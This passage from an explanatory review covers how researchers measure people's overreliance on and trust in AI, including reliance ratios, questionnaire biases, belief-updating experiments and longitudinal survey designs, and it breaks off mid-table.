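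Studies also define the rate of overreliance differently, so they can report very different rates for the same behaviour. Ruth switched to the chatbot's answer in three of the four cases where she was right and it was wrong, which gives 75%. An older approach counts every wrong answer she ended up sharing with the chatbot, including the two she would have given anyway, which gives 5/6, or 83%. Raees and Papangelis list a formula that divides her three switches to a wrong answer by all nine disagreements, which gives 33%.

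A high RSR can also be misleading by itself. Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI that was right about half of the reviews they saw. Some people saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw which words had influenced it.

| | RAIR | RSR | Switched to wrong advice (100% − RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 28.1% |
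| Verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 30.5% |

Without highlighted words, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues took the resulting RSR of 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have had an RSR of 71%. With highlighted words, the gap between the two switching rates grew from 1.5 percentage points to about 8. This suggests that highlighting helped people choose when to switch, though the rise in switching to right advice (RAIR) was only just significant (p = 0.05).

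Other kinds of explanation seem to make people follow advice more often whether or not it is right. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features of the case. But they also had a lower RSR than people who got no explanation, so reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look helpful.

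A single score that combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong can hide the same problem. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person follows it on a random 60% of questions, they respond appropriately 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). If they follow it on a random 70%, the score rises to 62%, although they are no better at spotting its errors. Something similar may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised a combined score by 2 to 4 percentage points. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain did not come from catching more errors.

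### Relying too much and relying on the wrong answers

Researchers calculate the ratios by judging each decision on its outcome. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that appropriate reliance is commonly defined this way, as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. But people don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so following a usually reliable AI can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

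In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that judging reliance by outcomes can lead to contradictions. People working with an AI often do worse than the AI would alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. But researchers may also find that most errors came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed the AI less.

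To avoid this, Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each kind of case. They define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person follows the AI. A person overrelies if their level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's.

Suppose Ruth and her chatbot disagree on 100 two-choice questions. Fifty are about tax concepts, and the chatbot is right on 90% of them. The other 50 are about current deductions, and it is right on only 30%. An ideal decision-maker would follow the chatbot on every concept question and no deduction questions. Ruth follows it on 40 concept questions and 30 deduction questions.

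| Policy | Expected right answers |
|---|---|
| Always keep Ruth's answer | 40 |
| Always follow the chatbot | 60 |
| Follow it only on concepts | 80 |
| Follow it on all 50 questions about concepts and 20 about deductions | 72 |
| What Ruth did | 60 |

The baseline is 60, the better result of always following the chatbot and never following it. The benchmark is 80, the best anyone could do by choosing case by case. The most Ruth could gain by choosing well is therefore 20 answers. Guo and colleagues divide what she lost into two parts:

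reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at her reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at her reliance level − her score) / (benchmark − baseline).

Ruth followed the chatbot 70 times instead of the ideal 50. Even if she had chosen those 70 cases perfectly, she would have got only 72 right, so her reliance loss is 8/20, or 40%. The other 60% is discrimination loss, which comes from following the chatbot in the wrong cases. If she had followed it 50 times, on 40 questions about concepts and 10 about deductions, she would have got 68 right, with no reliance loss but the same 60% discrimination loss.

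Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and co-workers, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of their lost performance. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Helping people see which answers to doubt would therefore have done more good than telling them how accurate the AI is on average.

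Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. The two-answer experiment may therefore underestimate reliance loss when people see an AI's answer straight away.

The method treats every decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't cover people who settle on a figure in between. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when every case is different, because researchers can't observe how often the AI fails on identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main calculations in effect let the ideal decision-maker learn from the results which cases the AI got wrong. This sets the benchmark too high and may count unavoidable mistakes as failures to discriminate. Their conclusions held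 when they grouped similar cases instead.

### Why better AI makes overreliance harder to measure

To calculate RSR, researchers need cases where the AI is wrong and the person's first answer is right. These cases become rarer as AI improves. If a person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, an AI that is right 80% of the time produces an average of 14 such cases per 100 decisions (100 × 0.7 × 0.2). An AI that is right 98% of the time produces an average of 1.4.

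| AI accuracy | Person right, AI wrong (needed for RSR) | Person wrong, AI right (needed for RAIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 24 |
| 90% | 7 | 27 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 28.5 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 29.4 |

In 100 decisions with the 98% AI, about one person in four would have no case that counts towards RSR, so researchers couldn't calculate their ratio. Collecting 100 such cases would take about 7,100 decisions, compared with about 700 for the 80% AI. Underreliance stays easy to measure, because people still make mistakes when the AI is right.

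Researchers can pool many people's decisions, but pooling doesn't show how one person's reliance changes. Someone who made 100 decisions a month with the 98%-accurate AI would provide between one and two useful cases a month, far too few to tell a gradual decline in vigilance from a sudden one.

The real number may be even lower, because the questions a good AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. If the person is right on only 40% of those questions, the number falls from 1.4 cases to 0.8.

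Guo and colleagues' measure has the same problem. A person who always follows the 98%-accurate AI gets 98 of 100 questions right, and one who also caught every error they could would get 99.4. The measure divides losses by this gain of at most 1.4 answers, so one lucky guess can change the result a great deal. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on hotel reviews in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting them. They concluded that this experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI can do better together.

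A common solution is to show people more errors than the AI would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they chose reviews for the experiment so that it was right on only half. This gave them plenty of wrong advice to study, but it also changed how much reliance was justified. The participants, who weren't told how accurate the AI was, were right about 55% of the time without help. In ordinary use, people who couldn't tell good advice from bad would do best to follow this AI every time, so switching to its answer in 30% of disagreements would be severe underreliance. In the experiment, the same people would have done slightly better to ignore it.

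Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance becomes more important as AI improves, because the remaining errors are more convincing and people will still have to oversee these systems for legal and social reasons.

### What changes with language models

People often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own, which leaves nothing to compare their final answer with. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by having people answer all the questions before they talked to the chatbot. Outside an experiment, a user's first thoughts may already include something the chatbot said a few messages earlier. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot can also influence how people frame a problem and what ideas they consider without making a recommendation.

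Reliance is harder to count when people can accept only part of an AI's answer. A chatbot may give arguments for both sides, or recommend one option for several reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone who accepts a chatbot's argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on it. When people use AI to draft text or plans, they may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and drop a third.

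Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the AI's text people keep, for example by counting the edits between its draft and the final version or comparing the meaning of each sentence. This can show how much of the text someone used, but not whether they were right to use it. If Ruth copies a chatbot's 200-word letter to the tax authority and changes one figure, almost all the text is the chatbot's, but she may have corrected its only mistake. If she instead rewrites every sentence and leaves the wrong figure in, the letter looks like her own work even though she relied on the chatbot for the figure.

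Many questions also have no agreed right answer. For these, Ibrahim and colleagues propose looking at what happens to the user. Reliance would count as overreliance if the user then failed to achieve what they wanted, which might take days or weeks to find out. This allows studies of career advice or emotional support, but it brings back the problem of grading decisions by their results, since someone who takes good advice about a job interview may still not get the job.

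Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have mostly tested the existing measures on classification tasks with a known right answer, and have hardly explored measures suited to generative AI. They also found little work on how a person's reliance develops as they keep using a system. Most of the studies recruited crowd workers or other people without expertise in the task, and about a third simulated the AI.

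Planting errors in a chatbot's answers lets researchers study open-ended work while knowing what is wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, had 77 people use a chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They instructed the chatbot to include 11 errors in its account of the article and 20 in its travel advice, and to defend them if challenged. For these two tasks, they measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in the final work. For the ranking, they measured how far people's answers were from an expert ranking, and compared the results with and without the chatbot.

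This measure doesn't require a first answer to the same question, but the score also depends on how much people write. A person who believes every error but hands in a very short summary will repeat few of them. The score is the number of repeated errors divided by the number of planted errors, including any the person never came across.

Liu and colleagues also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting, and looked for patterns that went with high or low overreliance scores. When planning the trip, people who showed the high-overreliance patterns copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who showed the low-overreliance patterns did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. People who overrelied less also tended to spend time reading the task before turning to the chatbot.

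If such patterns held up elsewhere, software could use them to warn people while they work. But some came from very few people, including one based on seven. The link with pasting is also partly a result of how overreliance was measured, since pasting a paragraph copies any errors in it. With a more accurate chatbot, the same habit might be an efficient way to work.

### What usage logs add and leave out

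Logs of ordinary chatbot use contain real questions and can cover the same people for months without relying on their memory. They can also show behaviour that final answers don't, such as whether people open the sources a chatbot cites. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people rarely opened them. On ChatGPT, which had the highest rates of the systems tested, participants hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was still high on most of the systems.

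A low click rate is weak evidence of overreliance. People may not click because they already know the answer, check it in another window or decide that a mistake wouldn't matter much. A click doesn't prove that someone checked the answer either, since they may close the page without reading it.

Researchers can also look at how users reply to a chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) analysed two large collections of conversations, one shared publicly by users and one recorded with users' consent. It classified replies by whether users checked the chatbot's claims, challenged them or went on without visible scrutiny. Some users in the last group may have checked the claims elsewhere. The analysis also excludes answers that received no reply, so it would miss Ruth if she copied a wrong answer onto her tax form and closed the chat.

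The classifier's errors also make the rate of checking uncertain. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels, but nobody measured how many cases of checking it missed. If it labels 5% of replies as checking, about 4.5% of all replies are correctly labelled as checking. If those are only half of the real cases, the true rate is about 9%.

More thorough tracking can discourage people from taking part. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded which sources they visited. Most people dropped out after the introduction, mainly because of the extension, and those who stayed may not be typical. Some of them could also have avoided the tracking by using a separate window.

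Even a complete log would lack most of what the two ratios require, because it seldom contains the user's own first answer and doesn't show which of the chatbot's answers were right. Researchers also can't tell from a log whether a user trusts the chatbot or is in a hurry, and they usually try to find out with questionnaires.

Companies could fill part of the gap by having experts check a random sample of past answers, then comparing how users responded to the right and wrong ones. If users questioned both equally often, they probably weren't noticing the errors during the chat, though some may have caught them later.

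## What trust questionnaires capture and miss

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. If someone answers the same questionnaire repeatedly, their ratings may show whether their trust rose or fell. The ratings show the shape of that change less reliably, because the measured shape can depend on the wording of the questions, the range of possible answers and how often the person has answered before.

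### The main questionnaires

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the most widely used trust questionnaire from a list of 96 words. They had 120 people rate how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and another 30 people judge how similar 30 of the words were to each other. They then sorted the similar words into 12 groups and wrote a statement for each. The statement "The system is reliable" came from a group that contained "reliability" and "honesty", but also "friendship" and "love".

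Jian and colleagues designed the scale to measure people's feelings about a type of system rather than a particular system they had just used, and said that it still needed validation. Researchers now routinely use it to measure trust in particular AI tools. In *It makes you think* (2025), users of an AI tool for office work received the original statements, with instructions to rate their impression of the system "while operating a machine".

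The Trust in Automation questionnaire (TiA), by Moritz Körber, is longer. It covers trust itself and things that may affect it, such as the system's competence and the developers' intentions (HRI Scale Database, *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, 2025). *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) cuts the Jian scale down to three items that people can answer repeatedly during a task. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) introduces a scale that separates trust based on reasoning from trust based on feeling.

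Researchers most often write their own trust questionnaires, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021). Many of these have only one item.

| Questionnaire | Items | Sample wording | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale | 12 | "I am wary of the system" | At the end of a task or a block of trials |
| TiA | 19 | "The system reacts unpredictably" | To study trust together with its possible causes |
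| Short Trust in Automation Scale (S-TIAS) | 3 | "I am confident in the AI assistant" | Repeatedly during a task |
| Cognitive and affective trust scale | 27 | Pairs of opposite words | To separate reasoned from emotional trust |
| Single rating | 1 | "How much did you trust the automatic controller of the steam pump?" | As often as after every trial |

Some items in the longer questionnaires can make trust seem to grow with experience when only familiarity has grown. The last of the 12 statements in the Jian scale is "I am familiar with the system". If a user's answer to it rises from 2 to 7 over a year and their other answers stay the same, their average rises by 5/12, or about 0.4 points. McGrath and colleagues found that this item had the weakest correlation with the rest of the scale, between 0.33 and 0.39.

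Researchers also change the wording. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, usually without testing them again. The version of the TiA in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has ten items, including one about whether explanations make it easier to decide when to trust the system. Someone could agree with that item because the explanations had exposed the system's mistakes, and their trust score would still rise.

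### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because the average trust and distrust ratings of words had a correlation of about −0.95. But that correlation is across words, not people. It shows that a word like "honesty" suggests trust and not distrust, but not that a person who trusts a system more also distrusts it less. For example, Ruth could trust her chatbot to explain tax concepts and distrust its figures for current deductions.

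Scharowski and colleagues showed each of 1,485 people in the United States a video of an AI working well and a video of an AI failing, and had them rate both on the Jian scale. One video showed a chatbot and the other a self-driving car. The failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

The researchers compared a statistical model in which one attitude lies behind all 12 answers with one in which trust and distrust are separate but related. The second model fitted better, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit) of 0.103, compared with 0.157 for the first. It still missed the researchers' target of below 0.06, although it met two other targets.

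Across all the ratings, trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70. Part of this came from the videos, because a failing AI lowered trust and raised distrust at the same time. The AI's quality accounted for about 45% of the variance in trust and 41% of the variance in distrust. If r is the correlation among people who watched AI of the same quality, then approximately

−0.70 = −√(0.45 × 0.41) + r · √(0.55 × 0.59),

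which gives r ≈ −0.47. By this rough calculation, knowing how much someone trusts a given system says only a moderate amount about how much they distrust it.

The wording of the items could also explain why the answers form two groups. Every distrust item is negative and every trust item positive, and people may misread negative statements or answer them less carefully. The answers could then separate even if people had only one attitude. Scharowski and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues both acknowledge this possibility. Researchers could test it by adding negative statements that express a lack of trust without distrust, such as "I have no particular reason to trust the system". If answers to these grouped with answers to the distrust items, wording would be the more likely explanation.

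McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items, but thought the 12 answers were consistent enough to average into one score. Scharowski and colleagues advise against averaging and recommend separate scores for trust and distrust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) also objects that a single score mixes two different things.

The choice matters most for people with little experience. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings by subtracting them from 8. A newcomer who has no reason either to trust or to distrust a chatbot might answer 1 to every item, which gives

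(7 × 1 + 5 × 7) / 12 = 3.5,

close to the middle of the scale. Suppose the newcomer's views then come to match the average ratings for the working chatbot in the videos, 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust. The combined score rises to 5.04, a gain of about 1.5 points, while the trust score alone rises by about 3.6. The combined score would hide more than half of the growth in trust.

### Do the scales inflate trust?

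Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found that the Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. If the bias adds the same amount to every rating, it cancels out when researchers calculate the change in a person's ratings. But it also pushes ratings towards the top of the scale, where they have less room to rise.

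The same difference between systems can also look larger on one scale than on another. In one of McGrath and colleagues' experiments, people read about an assistant that had recommended either a good or a bad phone plan. Those who read about the good recommendation scored 1.6 points higher on the 12-item scale and 2.6 points higher on the three-item scale. A study that used the three-item scale could therefore report a much larger loss of trust after a failure than one that used the 12-item scale, even if people reacted the same way in both.

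The short scale has no items about integrity. McGrath and colleagues found that scores still changed when participants read a story in which the assistant secretly favoured companies that had paid for a better position. But the customer in the story also ended up with a plan that cost more than necessary, so readers may have been reacting to the poor result. A better test would describe an assistant that has bad motives but still gives good advice.

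### Why most reported beliefs did not change

A scale from 0 to 100 seems to let people report much smaller changes in trust. In an experiment by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. In every trial they saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then reported how likely they thought the AI was to be right in future.

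An earlier analysis of 7,200 reports found that people changed their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. In *The Belief Update Gate*, the same researchers reanalyzed the reports and found that 67.3% were identical to the person's previous report and another 9.1% differed from it by less than 5 points.

To judge how much people should have changed their minds, the researchers used a Bayesian benchmark,

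belief = (S · p + c) / (S + c + f),

where p is the person's initial belief, c and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen so far, and S is the number of past answers the initial belief is worth. If Ruth starts at 70% and S is 10, one right answer should raise her belief to 8/11, or 73%, and one wrong answer should lower it to 7/11, or 64%.

The slope relating reported changes to the benchmark was 0.494, so reports moved about half as far as they should have. When the researchers left out every report that had not moved, the slope was 0.949. Rounding could produce a similar pattern, so these slopes don't establish that people either learn almost perfectly or don't learn at all.

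Suppose Ruth's belief rises steadily and she rounds it to the nearest ten.

| | Start | After 1 answer | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she believes | 70 | 72 | 74 | 76 | 78 |
| What she reports | 70 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |

Three of her four reports are unchanged, although she learns something every time. The other jumps by 10 points when her belief has risen by only 2. Leaving out the unchanged reports would make her seem to learn far faster than she does, and a graph of her answers would show a threshold that doesn't exist in her beliefs.

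An unchanged report can therefore mean that a person learned nothing, changed their mind too little to report it, rounded their answer, or stopped thinking about the question. People changed their reports in about 37% of the first three trials of each task and 29 to 33% of later ones. The drop could mean that beliefs settle as evidence builds up, since the benchmark also moves less with each answer, but it could also mean that people got bored.

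Rounding probably can't explain everyone whose reports stayed the same through all 30 trials. On average, their reports were about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. With S at 10, the ten answers in a task should have closed half of that gap, and rounding to the nearest ten could not hide a 15-point change. Some of these people may have learned nothing or given up on the question, while others may have started with very firm beliefs, for which S would be much larger.

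A stable group average is hard to interpret because individual changes can cancel out. *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) found that average trust in a collision-avoidance assistant barely differed between two scenarios, and interpreted this as a sign that trust had remained stable. The average would also stay the same if half the participants had gained trust and the other half had lost as much.

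### How a scale can create or hide a curve

Even if Ruth reports exactly what she believes, the scale can change the shape of the result. The odds that an answer is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). Suppose good experiences raise Ruth's log-odds by 1 every month.

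| Month | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Percentage she expects to be right | 50 | 73 | 88 | 95 | 98 |
| Gain in percentage points | | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

Ruth's belief grows steadily in log-odds but seems to level off in percentages. Neither scale suits every purpose. Over the last month, the number of right answers she expects rose only slightly, from about 95 per 100 to 98, but the drop in expected errors from about 5 per 100 to 2 makes a large difference when she is deciding whether to check the answers.

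The choice of scale can also create an apparent negativity bias, in which failures seem to change trust more than successes do. Suppose Ruth's trust is at 95%. A success that raises her log-odds by 1 adds about 3 percentage points, while a failure that lowers them by 1 removes about 7.5, so the failure looks more than twice as powerful in percentages. The scale can also change the shape of a trend. Steady growth from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 points appears to speed up in log-odds, where the last step is twice as large as the first.

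Some of the shapes in the first section remain after such changes of scale. If one person's trust rises and later falls, it does so on any scale that keeps higher trust above lower trust. Hysteresis also remains, because it depends only on whether trust is higher after one history than after another. Levelling off and unequal responses to good and bad events are less certain to remain, because both require comparing the sizes of changes at different points on the scale.

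A ceiling effect is a more severe distortion. Once people have chosen the highest answer, they can't report any further increase. If Ruth's trust were 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 in successive months, her answers on a seven-point scale would be 5, 6, 7, 7 and 7. In a group, people reach the top at different times, so the average flattens gradually, as it would if trust were actually levelling off. In *The Belief Update Gate*, people were less likely to change their report if it was already high. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible.

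Researchers can check for a ceiling by reporting how many people chose the top answer. They can also avoid a fixed top by asking whether trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same since the last question, a method that Kohn and colleagues describe. But these answers don't show how much trust changed, so nine slight increases and one collapse would count as a net rise of eight steps.

### When the question changes its meaning

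Ruth's answer to the same question can change because she interprets the question differently. Suppose she trusts her chatbot's explanations at 6 out of 7 and its figures at 3. When she uses it only for explanations, she rates her trust in "the AI" at 6. A year later she uses it mainly to fill in forms, so she thinks of its figures and answers 3. Her opinion of each function hasn't changed, but a survey would record a three-point drop in trust.

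The meaning of "AI" is especially likely to shift, since the word can refer to a chatbot, an agent that acts on a user's behalf or the companies that make them. The meaning of "trust" can shift too. Kohn and colleagues note that experience changes how strongly trust depends on judgements of a system's ability, benevolence and integrity. A new user might take a question about trust to be about accuracy, while an experienced one might think more about whether the company wants to sell them something.

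More specific questions help, such as how much a person trusts a named chatbot to state this year's tax deductions. Researchers could also include the same written description of an imaginary chatbot in every survey, like the stories McGrath and colleagues used. If people's ratings of that description changed over time, they were probably using the scale differently.

### The effect of being asked repeatedly

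To track trust closely, researchers have to interrupt people repeatedly with questionnaires. McGrath and colleagues warn that a 12-item questionnaire may influence how someone interacts with an AI. A question about whether the system is deceptive could make a person look for deception. Someone who remembers their last answer may also repeat it to seem consistent, or change it because being asked again seems to call for a different one.

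van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, built this influence into a model. In their experiment, 34 people judged whether pictures of faces were real and saw an AI's judgement each time. After every 28 pictures, they rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100. Some people's ratings swung widely from one block of pictures to the next.

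The model uses mathematics from quantum physics to represent trust between questions as a set of possible values with different weights, rather than one definite value. When a person gives a rating, these values collapse to a narrow range around it. From there, trust rises when the person agrees with the AI and falls when they disagree. The model matched the ratings reasonably well, but van der Meer and colleagues did not test whether asking people about their trust changes it, and they call the collapse a debatable assumption.

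Some of the swings may have come from chance variation in how often the AI agreed with people. The researchers programmed it to agree with each person about 75% of the time, in random order. If every picture was an independent draw, the agreement rate in a block of 28 would typically differ from 75% by about 8 percentage points (√(0.75 × 0.25/28) = 0.082), so people who paid attention would have had some reason to change their ratings.

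To test whether repeatedly asking people about trust affects their answers or behavior, researchers could randomly assign one group to be asked after every block and another only at the end. A difference in the groups' final ratings or use of the AI would show that the earlier questions had an effect. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the curves from experiments that ask about trust after every trial also apply to people who aren't asked repeatedly.

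### How well stated trust predicts reliance

Trust scores are very good predictors of what people say they would do. In McGrath and colleagues' first two experiments, a model including trust scores explained at least 70% of the variance in people's intentions to follow an AI's recommendation. But people rated "I can trust the system" and "I would follow the system's recommendation" in the same sitting, on similar scales and about an imaginary product. Some of the agreement may come from the similarity of the questions. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) asked whether people would share an AI's answer with a friend, which is closer to a real action but still an intention.

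The link with behaviour is weaker. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more tended to follow more of its advice, with a correlation of 0.425. Trust therefore accounted for about 18% of the variance in how much advice people followed (0.425² = 0.18).

Even this figure may be a poor guide to individuals. Participants saw different versions of the AI's explanations, and within three of these groups the correlation between trust and agreement was negative, at −0.35, −0.35 and −0.17, though the last could easily be due to chance. This can happen when groups differ in both trust and agreement. Suppose two people see a plain version, rate their trust 3 and 4, and follow 60% and 55% of its advice. Two others see a more persuasive version, rate their trust 5 and 6, and follow 80% and 75%. Across all four people, trust and agreement rise together,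 but within each pair the more trusting person follows less advice.

One participant commented, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests why sceptical people might agree with the AI more often. If the evidence supported the AI, checking would have led this person to accept its answer. Someone can therefore score low on trust but agree with the AI often and show little overreliance.

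Trust and reliance can also diverge because things other than trust affect reliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found in interviews and think-aloud sessions that students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, partly because social barriers made them reluctant to ask a person. Two people with the same trust score can also rely on an AI to different extents because they differ in self-confidence, which Gao and Lee's model includes.

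It also matters when people are asked about trust and what they are asked. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which a general propensity to trust did not predict reliance on AI. It instead looks at whether the trust people report after one decision predicts their reliance in the next. Even if it does, the score doesn't show whether that reliance is appropriate. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 studies used ratings or other subjective measures, but all of them needed behavioural measures as well.

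### What questionnaires do well

Questionnaires are good at detecting large differences between systems. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, average trust was 4.57 for the working chatbot and 2.00 for the failing one. When researchers randomly assign people to different systems and ask everyone the same questions, most wording problems affect both groups, so a difference this large is hard to attribute to the scale.

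Questionnaires can also reach people who leave no record of use. A log can't show why Ruth's brother has never opened the chatbot. Separate trust and distrust scores can help distinguish someone who knows little about it from someone who has decided it is dangerous. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that conversation records also leave users' private beliefs largely unobserved. Asking a short question right after an answer could show whether a user trusted it or was in a hurry, and asking only on a random sample of occasions would limit the interruption.

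## What repeated surveys can reveal about the shape of change

When researchers ask the same people about their trust every day, even accurate answers can suggest the wrong shape of change if the researchers look only at the average.

Suppose 100 people use a chatbot, and each has a trust of 0.9 until they come across a serious mistake. Their trust then drops to 0.3 in one step and stays there. If a different person comes across a mistake each day for 100 days, the average falls by 0.6/100, or 0.006, a day. A graph of the average is a straight line, although nobody's trust declined gradually. On day 50 the average is 0.6, but none of the 100 people has that level of trust.

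On day 50, half of the individual answers are 0.9 and half are 0.3. If everyone's trust had declined gradually, all the answers would be 0.6. But the same split could also appear if 50 people had always trusted the chatbot and 50 never had, so researchers have to follow each person to rule this out.

Researchers could also align people's ratings by the day of each person's largest drop. This recovers the step in the example, but it can also make random variation look like a step. If a person's trust never changes and their daily ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, their largest one-day fall in 100 days will typically be about 0.35. Ratings soon return to their usual level after a random fall, so researchers should check whether trust stayed low for weeks.

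### Differences between people and changes within a person

Researchers also use repeated surveys to test whether one thing leads to another, such as whether trusting a chatbot makes people use it more. A common method is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts later use from earlier trust while accounting for earlier use:

later use = a · earlier use + b · earlier trust + error.

The same model usually includes a matching equation for later trust. A positive b looks like evidence that trust increases use, but it can come from stable differences between people. Suppose enthusiasm for technology raises both trust and use, and neither affects the other. Trust in January, use in January and use in June all have correlations of 0.5 with each other. If each measure has a standard deviation of 1, then

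b = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.33.

This happens because use in January is only a rough guide to a person's enthusiasm. Trust in January adds information about that enthusiasm, so it helps predict use in June. *Inconclusive prospective associations between maternal emotional expressiveness and children's callous-unemotional traits* gives the same figure, 0.33, for an example in which the earlier variable has no direct effect on the later one.

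*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) uses simulations to show such spurious results. The model does not separate two questions: whether people who generally trust a chatbot more also use it more, and whether a person uses it more after their own trust has risen. The answers can be opposite. For example, Ruth may trust and use her chatbot more than her brother does, yet use it less in weeks when her trust is unusually high, because she no longer asks every question twice.

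A newer version, the random-intercept model, estimates each person's usual level and analyses only their departures from it. It needs at least three waves of data, according to *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression*. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites a warning that small samples can give unstable results with fewer than four waves. The model can also mislead if something outside it changes over time, as *Inconclusive effects between executive functions and symptoms of psychiatric disorders* describes. For example, a busy spring might raise both Ruth's trust and her use of AI for several months, and the model could then suggest that one had caused the other.

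*The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports that some researchers still defend the older model because they argue that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences. The title of *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* gives the opposing view. Neither version, in its usual form, reveals much about the shape of change, because each estimates a single slope, which assumes that equal changes in trust have equal effects.

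### How many surveys, and when

Two surveys show only the net change in trust. If Ruth rates her trust at 4 in January and 6 in July, it may have risen steadily, jumped in one day, or climbed to 7 and fallen back.

Three surveys can show that the rate of change varied, but they reveal little about how it varied. For example, ratings of 4, 6 and 6 are consistent with both a gradual levelling-off and a sudden jump between the first two surveys. A parabola can be fitted exactly to any three surveys, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the ratings followed that curve.

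Bends are also harder to measure than differences. Researchers can calculate a bend from three ratings as the first minus twice the second plus the third. If the random error in each rating has a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation of the error is √2, or about 1.4 points, for a difference between two ratings and √6, or about 2.4 points, for a bend. Researchers therefore need three times as many people to estimate an average bend as precisely as an average difference.

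The timing of surveys matters as much as their number. *Analyzing Ecological Momentary Assessment Data with State-Space Models* (2023), a guide for studies that survey people repeatedly in daily life, recommends taking more than two measurements per cycle of the process being studied. If Ruth's trust dips every April and recovers by October, an annual survey would miss the cycle, because it would always show low trust if held in April and high trust if held in October.

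A one-off switch has no cycle, so this rule can't be used to decide how often to survey people. That depends on which gradual changes the researchers want to rule out. Suppose Ruth's trust slides from 0.9 to 0.3 over ten days. If surveys are 30 days apart, the chance that one falls during the slide is only one in three. If none does, the slide will look like a sudden drop. Daily surveys would measure her trust about ten times during the slide.

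| Shape | Measurements that could show it |
|---|---|
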